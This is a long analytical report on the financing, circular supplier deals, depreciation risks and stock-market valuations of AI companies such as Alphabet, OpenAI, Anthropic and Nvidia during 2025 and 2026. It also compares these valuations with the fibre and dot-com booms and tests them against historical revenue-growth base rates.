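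At the end of September Alphabet had committed to buy $924 billion of equipment, computing capacity, energy and other supplies over several years, and had signed $152 billion of leases and similar agreements that had not yet started. Together these are more than five times its capital expenditure for 2026 and about twice its annualised revenue. Part of the $924 billion is for goods that Alphabet will resell to customers, so not all of it will go towards Alphabet's own data centres.

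OpenAI has reportedly committed about $750 billion up to 2030, though it publishes no accounts to confirm the figure. That would be fifteen years of revenue at its November 2026 rate. If their forecasts proved too optimistic, Alphabet could cover the losses from its advertising profits, but OpenAI would need new investors or more lenient suppliers.

The Bank of England has added up all these obligations for the four large cloud companies, Oracle, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The total is slightly over $4 trillion and covers debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). It is useful as a sign of how little freedom the companies have to cut spending if customers buy less AI than expected. It is not an estimate of losses (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing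 Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026), since the companies will get computers and electricity for most of the money.

### How a circular deal works

AI developers can't borrow as cheaply as Alphabet, so some of them get money from the companies that supply them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a simple illustration, which TechDefused reports. A gigawatt of computing, measured by the electricity it needs, costs about $50 billion. A chipmaker such as Nvidia might invest $10 billion to cover the first year, and the developer pays the rest as it goes along. With a few invented details, the deal works like this:

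1. The chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in the developer.
2. The developer signs a contract with a data-centre company for one gigawatt of computing, at $10 billion a year for five years.
3. The data-centre company uses the contract to persuade lenders to finance the building and equipment, and buys $30 billion of chips from the chipmaker.
4. The developer pays for the first year with the chipmaker's $10 billion.
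5. From the second year on, the developer has to find $10 billion a year from customers or new investors.

The chipmaker reports $30 billion of sales, a third of which matches money it invested in the developer. If the developer's customers pay for the later years, everyone does well, and the chipmaker also owns shares in a growing company. Amodei considers such deals reasonable in principle, and Anthropic has made some on a smaller scale.

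If the customers don't come, the developer stops paying in the second year. The chipmaker's shares in the developer lose most of their value and its new orders stop, but it has already received its $30 billion. The lenders lose the most. They have received at most one year of repayments and are left with a data centre that has no tenant. In the 1990s, Lucent lent carriers the money to buy its equipment, so it bore much more of this risk itself.

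Selling shares to a supplier is also safer for the developer than borrowing from it. The developer owes no interest on the shares, so this funding can't force it into bankruptcy, though its five-year computing contract still can.

For its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF examined 14 such transactions, in which investors, led by large cloud companies, put money into financially weaker AI companies. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, by IMF officials Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), puts the totals since 2023 at about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Stan reports that the companies that received the investment owe about $320 billion of the debt, and that a handful of them account for most of the financing and most of the promises.

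Investors and lenders have therefore supplied about 68 cents for each dollar of promised revenue, which shows that the customers behind these orders depend heavily on other people's money. It doesn't mean that 68% of the revenue is artificial, because much of the debt probably came from outside lenders and the promises run for years.

The IMF calls the main danger of suppliers investing in their own customers "wrong-way risk". When a customer cuts its orders, the supplier's investment in that customer loses value at the same time, and so does the debt in the deal.

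In April the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) listed AI spending by large technology companies among the reasons global share prices had risen earlier. By October the IMF considered a fall in AI shares and debt one of the three main risks to financial markets, and thought these deals could make such a fall worse. Outsiders find it hard to judge how much worse because companies disclose few of the terms. The BIS also warned in June that a borrower might pledge the same asset to several lenders, according to Quartz (2026).

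### The comparison with fibre

American carriers left most of their fibre unused, but cloud companies have been short of computing capacity. In October 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", and Anthropic had just bought extra computing at high short-term prices. This shortage makes AI equipment that is already running a much safer investment than the fibre was.

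Current demand is weaker evidence that the equipment companies have ordered for 2028 will be needed, because demand can reverse within months, as it did for Cisco in early 2001. Some of the current demand also comes from developers that pay for computing with investors' money.

Better technology could create a surplus of computing capacity even if nobody builds another data centre, just as better equipment multiplied the capacity of existing fibre. AI companies are learning to get more from each chip. Meta told investors in October that it expected to make its AI model, Muse, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. The same chips could then handle ten times as many requests, so some would sit idle unless people used Muse ten times as much.

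So far, customers have responded to better and cheaper AI by using much more of it, as the rapid rise in spending by Anthropic's existing customers shows. Telecommunications companies also believed that customers would always use more capacity, and they were wrong. AI companies have better evidence for this belief, but only two or three years of it.

Chips also wear out or become obsolete much sooner than cable. Alphabet says that servers and networking equipment, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure, generally have a useful life of six years. The other 35% goes to data centres, whose parts last from seven to forty years. If the same split applied to all $730 billion of the four companies' spending in 2026, and the buildings lasted twenty years on average, depreciation would be:

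| Assumption | Yearly depreciation on the spending of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Servers last six years | $92 billion |
| Servers last four years | $131 billion |
| Everything lasts 25 years, like cable | $29 billion |

The six-year life is an accountants' judgement, and it may be too long for AI chips. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly. Chips can stay in use after better ones appear, but their owners may have to charge less to rent them out.

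Servers' short lives make a wrong forecast more expensive for the builder. If customers come five years late, a cloud company will need to buy most of its servers again, whereas a carrier's cable still worked after such a delay, even if creditors had taken it over by then. Depreciation also delays the effect on the profits reported to shareholders. Under the six-year assumption, more than $630 billion of the $730 billion has yet to be deducted from profits after a full year, although the cash has already been spent.

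A surplus of chips would end sooner than the surplus of fibre did. The new owner of 360networks' Atlantic cable had paid so little that it could undercut competitors for many years, while someone who bought a bankrupt company's chips could do so for only a few. A shorter surplus would help the companies that survived, but the public would be left with less, because most of the money went on chips, which, unlike the buildings and power connections, would not remain useful.

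The builders are financially far stronger than the telecommunications companies were. 九万里 argues that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon have profitable older businesses to fall back on, and that they can postpone projects or shift computing capacity to other customers. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* finds the debts of the five largest builders, including Oracle, still manageable and does not expect a repeat of the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. A weak year for AI would hurt these companies but would not bankrupt the largest of them the way a shortage of traffic bankrupted Global Crossing.

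This is a good argument about the four large cloud companies, but their commitments weaken it, because a company that has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of supplies can't postpone all its spending. Growth is also slowing in some of their older businesses. Google's search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 12% in the third, Chittum reports, and some investors fear that AI is taking its users.

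Smaller builders are much more like the carriers of 2000. CoreWeave rents out data-centre capacity to AI companies and has borrowed heavily to build it. In October 2026 its five-year bonds yielded 15%, up from 10% in July, according to a press report quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). The price of insuring its debt implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years. That probably overstates the chance, because sellers of such insurance charge extra for taking the risk. Even so, a company that has to pay 15% interest on new loans will struggle to build at a profit.

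Losses at such companies could spread further than they appear to. A pension fund might own technology shares, part of a data-centre project and a fund that lends to AI companies, and treat these as three separate risks. Chicago Booth points out that all three may depend on the same future demand for AI. The financing is more interconnected in this respect than it was for the fibre build, when the carriers themselves owed most of the debt.

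### Ordering computing a year too early

An AI developer can correctly predict how much AI people will eventually buy and still go bankrupt if its timing is off by a year, as Amodei explained in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and reached roughly $10 billion at the end of 2025. If that pace continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centres take one or two years to build and reserve, so Anthropic had to decide in early 2026 how much computing it wanted at the end of 2027. In theory, it could have ordered $1 trillion worth of computing a year.

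But if revenue then came to $800 billion, Anthropic would owe $200 billion more than it took in, before paying any staff. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that nothing could save the company from bankruptcy in that case. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach only $250 billion. The Decoder also reports his warning that even a technical breakthrough might take years to bring in money.

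Amodei also gave Patel a simplified model of a developer's profits. The developer pays $100 billion a year for computing and plans to use half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research. It has to order the computing before it knows how much customers will buy. If they buy less, it can use the spare computers for research, but the bill stays the same. The table extends his example to other levels of revenue and, like the original, leaves out all other costs:

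| Revenue | Computing for customers | Computing for research | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion profit |
| $150 billion, as planned | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion profit |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | none |
| $75 billion, a year late if revenue doubles yearly | $25 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion loss |
| $15 billion, a year late if revenue grows tenfold yearly | $5 billion | $95 billion | $85 billion loss |

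The faster a developer expects to grow, the more money it loses if that growth comes a year late. A company that planned for sales to double could probably find investors to cover a $25 billion loss. One that planned for tenfold growth would need to raise $85 billion just after missing its forecast.

Patel objected that ordering too little computing is also risky for a developer, because a competitor that buys $1 trillion of it could build better models. Amodei agreed that the competitor would gain something but thought it might go bankrupt first. Such rivalry can push an industry to build too much even when each company sees the danger.

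In Amodei's model, a developer that orders too little computing earns more profit because customers use computers it had meant for research. Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 suggest the model is too simple. The company bought extra computing at short notice instead of giving up research, and the high prices it paid helped turn its operating profit into a loss.

His caution about the $1 trillion order looks well judged so far. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $80 billion in October 2026, close to the tenfold pace, but it was by then doubling only about every ten months. At that rate it would be about $210 billion at the end of 2027, roughly a fifth of what the order would have cost for one year.

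## AI share prices, 2023 to December 2026: the rise, the warnings and the fall

For most of the three years after ChatGPT's release, investors in AI shares made money almost whenever they bought. That ended in 2026, at different times for different companies. Intel and several other suppliers had lost more than half their peak value by late November, but Anthropic's shares set a record on 4 December.

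### Nvidia's rise and the warnings of 2025

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. In May 2023 it forecast about $11 billion of revenue for the next quarter, while analysts had expected about $7 billion, and its shares rose 24% in a day. Its market value passed $1 trillion within weeks, $3 trillion in June 2024 and $5 trillion in October 2025. On its worst day, in January 2025, Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, about $590 billion, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that it could train a strong model cheaply.

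Growth in profit matched most of the rise in Nvidia's share price, which was never true of the internet companies. The share price rose about twentyfold between 2022 and August 2026. Profit rose 27-fold, from $4.4 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to more than $120 billion three years later. That first year was a poor one for Nvidia, and profit rose about twelvefold if measured from the year before.

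The best-known warnings came in the second half of 2025. In August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, though he also thought AI was the most important development in a long time. On 8 October the Bank of England reported that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, and that by some measures American shares were about as expensive as at the peak of the internet boom. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, made the same comparison that day.

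Those who disagreed pointed to profits. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, pointed out that the leading AI companies had earnings, unlike many companies of the 1990s. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in November that he saw no bubble. The IMF's chief economist thought a crash like that of 2000 was possible but would be less dangerous to the financial system, because companies were paying for AI mostly out of their own cash. That argument was fair in 2025 but is weaker now that spending exceeds the large cloud companies' cash flow.

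The warnings were little help in timing the market. The Nasdaq Composite closed at 23,043 on the day of the Bank of England's report and reached its record, about 20% higher, almost exactly a year later. On 4 December 2026, after the fall, it was still 5% above its level on the day of the report, a gain roughly equal to the return on short-term government bonds over the same period.

### When the shares peaked

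In June 2026 SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, raised $85.7 billion in what was then the largest listing ever. It sold its shares at $135, and they closed 19% higher on their first day.

Some AI shares had already peaked. MiniMax, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, peaked in mid-March, and its rival Zhipu peaked in late June at a market value of more than HK$1 trillion, according to TMTPost's *AI开始挤泡沫* (2026). Intel set a record on 18 June. The Nasdaq Composite reached its highest close later, on 6 October, and Apple set another record a week after that. The dates for Intel and Apple come from headlines published alongside 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026), and either share may have risen a little higher later.

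Shares also peaked at different times during the internet boom. Amazon's began falling three months before the Nasdaq did. The index gives more weight to larger companies, so gains at a few of the largest can raise it while many smaller companies' shares fall.

The broad fall came on 5 November, two days after the Democrats won the American midterm elections. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5%, leaving it nearly 12% below its record. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell 9% and its competitor Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) fell 17%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that an index of chip companies dropped by as much as 11.2% during the day, to its lowest in more than six months. Chip shares had risen so steeply in the spring that this fall only returned them to about their early May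 prices.

Huang left Nvidia in November, and its shares had their worst week since 2008. They rose by almost 30% on 23 November, when the company reinstated him, and fell again after senators questioned him about advanced chips that had ended up in China.

On 4 December a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled at about $50 billion set off another fall. Nvidia fell 7.8%, Oracle 9.5% and CoreWeave 12.2%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*. The Nasdaq Composite lost 2.4% and closed at 24,187, only slightly below its close on 5 November. Oracle, which has a $300 billion data-centre contract with OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). Even so, more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day.

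### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each. On 18 November it sold them for $83 and raised $81.3 billion. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the company raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately at the same price to buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. The banks that managed the sale then used their right to buy more shares, which brought the total for the public sale to $93.5 billion, the largest listing on record.

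At $83 a share, the company had a fully diluted market value of about $1.5 trillion. A fully diluted value includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those for employees. The other values below assume the same number of shares, about 18 billion.

| 2026 | Share price | Fully diluted market value |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, price in the listing | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion |
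| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.5 trillion |
| Lowest price that week | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $2.2 trillion |
| 4 December, close | about $126 | $2.3 trillion |

The price rose by about 70% in less than two weeks, and news about the business can explain little of that. A shortage of shares is a more likely cause. The public sale covered only about 6% of the company, close to the 5% of Palm that 3Com sold in 2000. Index funds must buy a company's shares when it joins their index, whatever the price. An analytics firm quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) estimated that such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

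The dates fit this explanation. Anthropic joined the global indexes of MSCI, a large index provider, at the close of trading on 30 November, and its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 3 December, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100, an index of its largest non-financial companies, on 21 December. Funds worth more than $800 billion follow that index. The announcement came after trading had closed, so it can help explain the 4.1% rise on 4 December, but not the 8.3% rise on 3 December unless investors expected it.

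### OpenAI's search for money

OpenAI had a harder time raising money. In September it sought $30 billion at a market value of at least $1.4 trillion. When too few investors came forward, it lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and by early December it had secured about $11 billion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays these figures from the Financial Times, along with one financial adviser's remark that no wealthy client had shown interest. OpenAI has also postponed its own listing to the first half of 2027.

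OpenAI is asking for a price 47% above the $852 billion at which investors valued it earlier in 2026. Its difficulty getting that price is therefore weak evidence that investors have given up on it, but a company that lost more than $10 billion in one quarter cannot wait long for a better price. Anthropic's success may also have hurt OpenAI, because investors who want to own part of an AI developer can now buy shares that they can sell the next day.

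### Valuations compared with 2000

| | Internet boom | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, price to ten-year average profit | 44, in December 1999 | 38–40, in the first half of the year |
| Technology companies, forward price-to-earnings ratio | about 50 | about 30, in the first half of the year |
| Leading equipment supplier, price-to-earnings ratio | 187 (Cisco) | about 41 (Nvidia), in the first half of the year |
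| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | about 27% | 36–40%, in the first half of the year |
| New technology listings, price-to-sales ratio | 43 (median for 1999) | 43 (Anthropic, at $83 a share) |

Most of the figures for 2026 come from The Next Web's *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not*. It describes Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio of 41 as a forward ratio, which is based on expected profit. But the ratio is probably based on the past year's profit of $120 billion, since 41 times that is $4.9 trillion, close to what Nvidia was worth. Its forward ratio would then have been even lower.

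The ratio of share price to ten-year average profit adjusts profits for inflation and smooths out good and bad years. It also makes fast-growing companies look expensive. If a company's profit has grown by 15% a year for ten years, its average profit is only 58% of the latest figure, so a share that costs 20 times last year's profit costs 35 times the average. Profits also grew fast in the 1990s, so this doesn't invalidate the comparison with 1999. But it does make a ratio of 40 less alarming than it looks beside the long-run average of about 17.

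Relative to profits, AI shares were much cheaper than internet shares had been, and they have become cheaper since. But the profits may not last. Most of Nvidia's come from the data-centre boom itself, and if they halved while its share price stayed the same, a price-to-earnings ratio of 41 would become 82. The economist John Higgins, quoted by The Next Web, thought a bubble in share prices might already be deflating while a bubble in the underlying profits was still growing.

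AI developers have little or no profit, so investors have to compare them by sales. Anthropic's recognised revenue in the year to September was about $35 billion. Its listing price of $83 a share valued it at 43 times that revenue, the same as the median for technology companies that listed in 1999, and its price of $126 on 4 December valued it at 65 times. OpenAI, at $1.25 trillion, would be valued at about 46 times its sales of roughly $27 billion in the same period. Anthropic's sales have grown so fast that a full year's total is badly out of date. The ratios fall to 19 at the listing and 28 on 4 December if October's annualised revenue of $80 billion is used instead. But the median company of 1999 had sales of only $12 million, which made it far easier for it to multiply its sales than it is for Anthropic.

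### The falls of 2000 and 2026

On 22 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal columnist James Mackintosh compared seven technology companies that investors owned in both booms. Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, measured how far each had fallen from its high by the end of 2000 and by late November 2026:

| Company | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
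| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Simple average | 52% | 51% |

The averages are almost the same. The S&P 500 had also fallen by a similar amount from its high, nearly 15% by the end of 2000 and 12% by November 2026. In both years investors moved into other industries. In 2026, for example, health-care shares rose 24% between late April and November.

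The Nasdaq Composite, by contrast, had lost about 12% by 4 December 2026, compared with 51% by the end of 2000. Mackintosh's seven companies sell chips, disk drives, network equipment and business software, which companies stop buying when an investment boom ends. They are a good sample of the suppliers but not of technology as a whole. In 2000 the shares of nearly every large company on the Nasdaq fell, which has not happened so far in 2026.

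Similar falls are also a poor guide to what comes next. After the end of 2000 the Nasdaq lost another 55%, but Nvidia's shares roughly quadrupled in 2001 before they collapsed in 2002. Mackintosh thinks the 2001 recession is the main difference between the two periods, because it hurt companies that had nothing to do with the internet and caused a second round of selling. The United States was not clearly in recession in late 2026. Employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November, but unemployment was only 4%.

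### What statistical tests can detect

Economists have developed tests for bubbles based on price patterns. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) propose applying several of these tests to AI shares, industry by industry, and combining the results with evidence on sales, investors' mood and the return on data-centre spending.

The simplest measure in their framework is the gap between a share's price and an estimate of its value, both in logarithms:

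Residual exuberance = log(price) − log(estimated value)

The size of the gap depends on whose estimate of the company's value is used. In October the research firm New Constructs estimated that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion. The listing value of $1.5 trillion was about ten times that, which is a gap of 2.3. An investor who believed the company was worth $1.5 trillion would calculate a gap of zero.

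A second group of tests avoids estimating value and asks whether a price has grown explosively. The analyst fits this equation to the price record, usually in logarithms:

Change in price = a + b × previous price + random movement

Economists expect b to be zero for an ordinary share, meaning that a high price today does not make tomorrow's rise any larger. If b is clearly above zero, each rise adds to the next. A bubble that has burst can look ordinary over the full period, so the analyst repeats the calculation for many shorter periods, takes the highest result and checks whether prices that move at random would often produce one as high. The SADF version of the test starts every period on the same date. The GSADF version also varies the starting date, which helps to find several bubbles in one price record.

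Phillips, Wu and Yu, who introduced the first version of the test in 2011, applied it to the Nasdaq of the 1990s and dated the start of the explosive growth to mid-1995. The test thus gave a warning well before Greenspan's speech, but far too early for an investor. The index stood at about 1,000 then and never fell that low again, even in October 2002, so someone who sold at the first signal would have missed the boom and could not have bought back at a lower price.

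Wang and Chen also include a method that tries to predict the end of a boom. It fits prices to a curve that rises faster and faster, with shorter and shorter swings, towards a critical date:

log(price) = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m × cos(w × log(T − t) − f)

Here t is today's date and T is the predicted end date of the boom. The analyst must choose seven numbers, including T, to fit the curve. A curve this flexible can match many ordinary rises, so Wang and Chen call for careful calibration.

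None of these tests can show that investors were wrong, because prices also grow explosively when expected profits do, as Nvidia's did. Wang and Chen acknowledge this and rely mainly on published evidence about sales, spending and valuations to conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it. In May 2026 they saw the danger mostly in unlisted model developers, data-centre projects and companies with thin profits, and considered the largest listed suppliers better supported. Over the next six months investors did nearly the opposite, cutting Nvidia's share price by almost half and raising Anthropic's valuation from $965 billion to $2.3 trillion. Wang and Chen may still be right, since Anthropic may be overvalued and Nvidia undervalued, but their classification did little to help predict prices.

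### Why AI shares fell

The most popular explanation for the fall on 5 November is political. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) links it to voters' rejection of data centres two days earlier. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Pauses would hurt companies that sell chips for new buildings, but they should help companies that already own data centres, because tenants would compete for a limited supply. CoreWeave nevertheless fell by about 12% that day, and the cost of insuring its debt reached a record, which suggests that investors were at least as worried about its borrowing as about the vote. Politics also can't explain why Intel and Zhipu peaked in June.

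Higher interest rates explain more. The yield on ten-year American government bonds was 5.02% on 4 December, compared with a little over 4% at the end of 2025, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main rate again within days. If the discount rate rises from 8% to 9%, a mature company that grows by 4% a year loses 20% of its value. A company that will take ten years to reach that stage loses 27%, because investors also discount the ten-year wait more heavily. Higher rates also make data centres more expensive to finance. In an October essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the investor Ruchir Sharma had predicted that rising bond yields would end the boom by cutting off its credit. But higher rates should have hurt Anthropic more than almost any other company, because so much of its value depends on profits far in the future.

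Disappointing demand is the obvious reason for the fall of 4 December. The Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes a deeper worry about whether AI can produce enough profit to justify the spending on chips and data centres. OpenAI's flat revenue added to that worry, but the news came months after many of the shares had peaked. Luke Lango, an analyst quoted by Kiplinger, thinks customers are moving from OpenAI to other suppliers rather than buying less AI, and Anthropic's rise on the same day supports his view.

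Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, offers two other reasons in *Game over, man* (2026). He expects Nvidia to finance its customers less generously, and he argues that AI developers have no lasting technical advantage over one another. The first would explain why shares in companies that depend on outside financing, such as CoreWeave, have fallen so far. Customers seem to have left OpenAI easily, which supports the second, although investors in Anthropic evidently disagree.

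Health-care shares rose strongly in these months while chip shares fell. This does not fit well with the European Central Bank economists' rational explanation, that AI's risks are spreading to the whole economy, which implies that shares in general should suffer. Investors probably became more doubtful about the companies that supply data centres or borrow to build them, but stayed confident in at least one developer, Anthropic. How confident will be clearer once index funds have finished buying Anthropic's shares and its employees and early investors are free to sell more of theirs.

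## What revenue AI valuations require, and whether markets have grown that fast

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares at the listing price of $83 valued the company at $1.5 trillion. If they require a return of 10% a year, its market value has to reach $3.9 trillion by late 2036. Assume that by then Anthropic keeps 25% of its revenue as profit and investors value the company at 25 times that profit. Each dollar of annual revenue then supports $6.25 of market value, so the company needs about $620 billion of sales a year. Its sales were running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so they have to grow by 25% a year for ten years.

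These assumptions are generous. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in October 2026 investors were paying 8.36 times revenue for Alphabet and 6.66 times for Meta. Valuing Anthropic at 6.25 times revenue in 2036 therefore assumes that it will be almost as profitable and promising then as Meta is now. Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter was 8%, excluding its donation charge.

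| Change to the assumptions | Required revenue | Growth needed from $68 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $620 billion in 2036 | 25% a year |
| Profit margin of 35% | $440 billion in 2036 | 21% a year |
| Profit margin of 15% | $1.04 trillion in 2036 | 31% a year |
| Final price-to-earnings ratio of 20 | $780 billion in 2036 | 28% a year |
| Margin of 20% and final ratio of 20, as for the internet companies | $970 billion in 2036 | 30% a year |
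| Fifteen years instead of ten | $1.0 trillion in 2041 | 20% a year |
| Price of 4 December, $2.3 trillion | $950 billion in 2036 | 30% a year |

If buyers paid $1.5 trillion for the company expecting $620 billion of revenue in 2036, but it doesn't reach that figure until 2041, it was worth only about $930 billion when they bought it.

Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, objects to valuations of this kind because "the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics". The table supports his point, since varying the margin alone within a plausible range moves the answer from $440 billion to more than $1 trillion. But his objection is stronger against analysts who forecast revenue to estimate what a company is worth than against working backwards from the price, which shows only what a buyer has to believe.

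### The same sums for Cisco and OpenAI

At its peak in March 2000, Cisco was worth about $550 billion and had annual sales of $18.9 billion. To justify that valuation, its sales had to grow 28% a year, to about $230 billion in 2010, assuming a 25% profit margin and a final price-to-earnings ratio of 25. They grew 8% a year and reached $40 billion.

Anthropic has to grow its sales by 25% a year, which would multiply them by nine in ten years, while Cisco had to grow by 28% a year, which would have multiplied its sales by twelve. But Cisco was already keeping 14% of its revenue as profit. Its sales had also risen by more than half in the year before the peak, so fast recent growth did not protect its shareholders.

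OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. To justify that under the assumptions used for Anthropic, it needs about $520 billion of sales in 2036, which means growing 29% a year from its third-quarter annual pace of $40 billion. Together, the two companies need $1.14 trillion of sales in 2036, which means growing 27% a year from a combined $108 billion.

Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with the internet companies of February 2000 requires using a margin of 20% and a final ratio of 20 for both groups. On those assumptions, the internet sector needed sales growth of 36% a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic need 32%. The AI figure is lower because it starts from the latest quarter's sales, while the internet figure starts from the previous year's. Measured from their sales over the past year, OpenAI and Anthropic need about 40%. The latest quarter is probably the better starting point because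 their sales have grown so quickly, but on either basis their valuations require about as much growth as internet share prices did in 2000.

### How often large companies have grown that fast

*The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) measured sales growth, in 2015 dollars, at the world's thousand most valuable listed companies from 1950 to 2015. Anthropic's sales pace of $68 billion is a little under $50 billion in 2015 dollars. If inflation is 2.5% a year, its 25% growth is about 22% after inflation.

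| Starting sales, 2015 dollars | Ten-year cases | Grew at least 15% a year | At least 20% | At least 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12–25 billion | 3,909 | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| $25–50 billion | 1,787 | 1.8% | 0.3% | none |
| Over $50 billion | 1,099 | 0.9% | none | none |

Only 6 of the 1,787 cases nearest to Anthropic's size reached 20%, or about one in 300. Even that may overstate the odds, because a company is counted once for every starting year, so the six cases may come from one or two companies. The table also leaves out companies that didn't survive the ten years, and about half of all listed companies disappear within a decade of listing.

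After the period the data cover, Amazon grew slightly faster than Anthropic's listing price requires. Its sales rose 26% a year, from $48.1 billion in 2011 (close to Anthropic's current annualized sales after adjusting for inflation) to $469.8 billion in 2021. But Amazon kept only about 7% of its 2021 revenue as profit. At that margin, Anthropic would need $2.2 trillion of sales to justify its listing price.

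Nvidia has grown faster still. Its sales were $61 billion in the financial year ending January 2024, and Wang and Chen report $81.6 billion in a single quarter early in 2026. Nearly all of that came from data centres, so Nvidia is an exception only if the AI boom lasts.

These base rates may mislead for AI, because most companies with $25 billion of sales were decades old and sold oil, cars or insurance to people who already bought them. Anthropic released its first product in 2023. The best comparison would be with other very young companies of its size, but there have been hardly any.

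Fast growth persists a little. Mauboussin and colleagues put the correlation between a company's sales growth in one five-year period and the next at 0.19, where 1 would mean that fast growers always stayed equally far ahead. On this evidence, a company that beat the average by 50 percentage points a year for five years would beat it by only about 10 points a year over the next five. It is unclear how well this pattern holds for growth as extreme as Anthropic's.

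Their book also cites a forecast from February 2015, when Elon Musk hoped to raise Tesla's sales by 50% a year for a decade, from about $6 billion. No company of that size had ever sustained even 35% for a decade. Musk's plan implied sales of about $346 billion, but Tesla sold about $95 billion in 2025. It fell short, as the base rates suggested it would, although it still grew faster than almost every company in the tables.

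A similar test of OpenAI has so far had the opposite result. Morgan Stanley compared the company's plan to increase revenue from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029 with nearly 18,900 five-year records of American companies. No company of similar starting size had grown by the required 108% a year, according to iTiger's *Oracle's Guidance Exceeds Expectations, But Historical Data Paints a Cautious Picture*. Yet OpenAI will probably have revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, more than it would have reached in 2027 by growing 108% every year. It would then need to grow 61% a year to reach the target, though its lack of growth in the autumn makes even that doubtful.

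### A valuation of $144 billion and one of $2.7 trillion

New Constructs, a stock research firm, gives the lowest prominent valuation of Anthropic in *Anthropic Is The Most Ridiculous IPO of 2026* (2026). The firm became known partly for a similar warning about the office company WeWork, whose listing collapsed in 2019. Its report, published on 6 October before Anthropic's accounts were public, tested a market value of $2 trillion. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) gives the report's three scenarios, which all start from Anthropic's 2025 sales of $4.6 billion.

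| Sales growth from 2028 to 2035 | After-tax operating margin | Operating profit in 2035 | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% a year | 10% throughout | $358 billion | $2 trillion |
| 36% a year | not given | not given | $1.1 trillion |
| 20% a year | rises to 20% | $89 billion | $144 billion |

New Constructs estimates that Anthropic would need $3.6 trillion of revenue in 2035 to be worth $2 trillion. That is about 1.4 times the combined sales of seven of the largest technology companies. The figure is so high largely because this scenario assumes a profit margin of 10%. New Constructs assumes 20% in the scenario that produces a low valuation, and at that margin Anthropic would need only half the revenue to earn the same profit in 2035.

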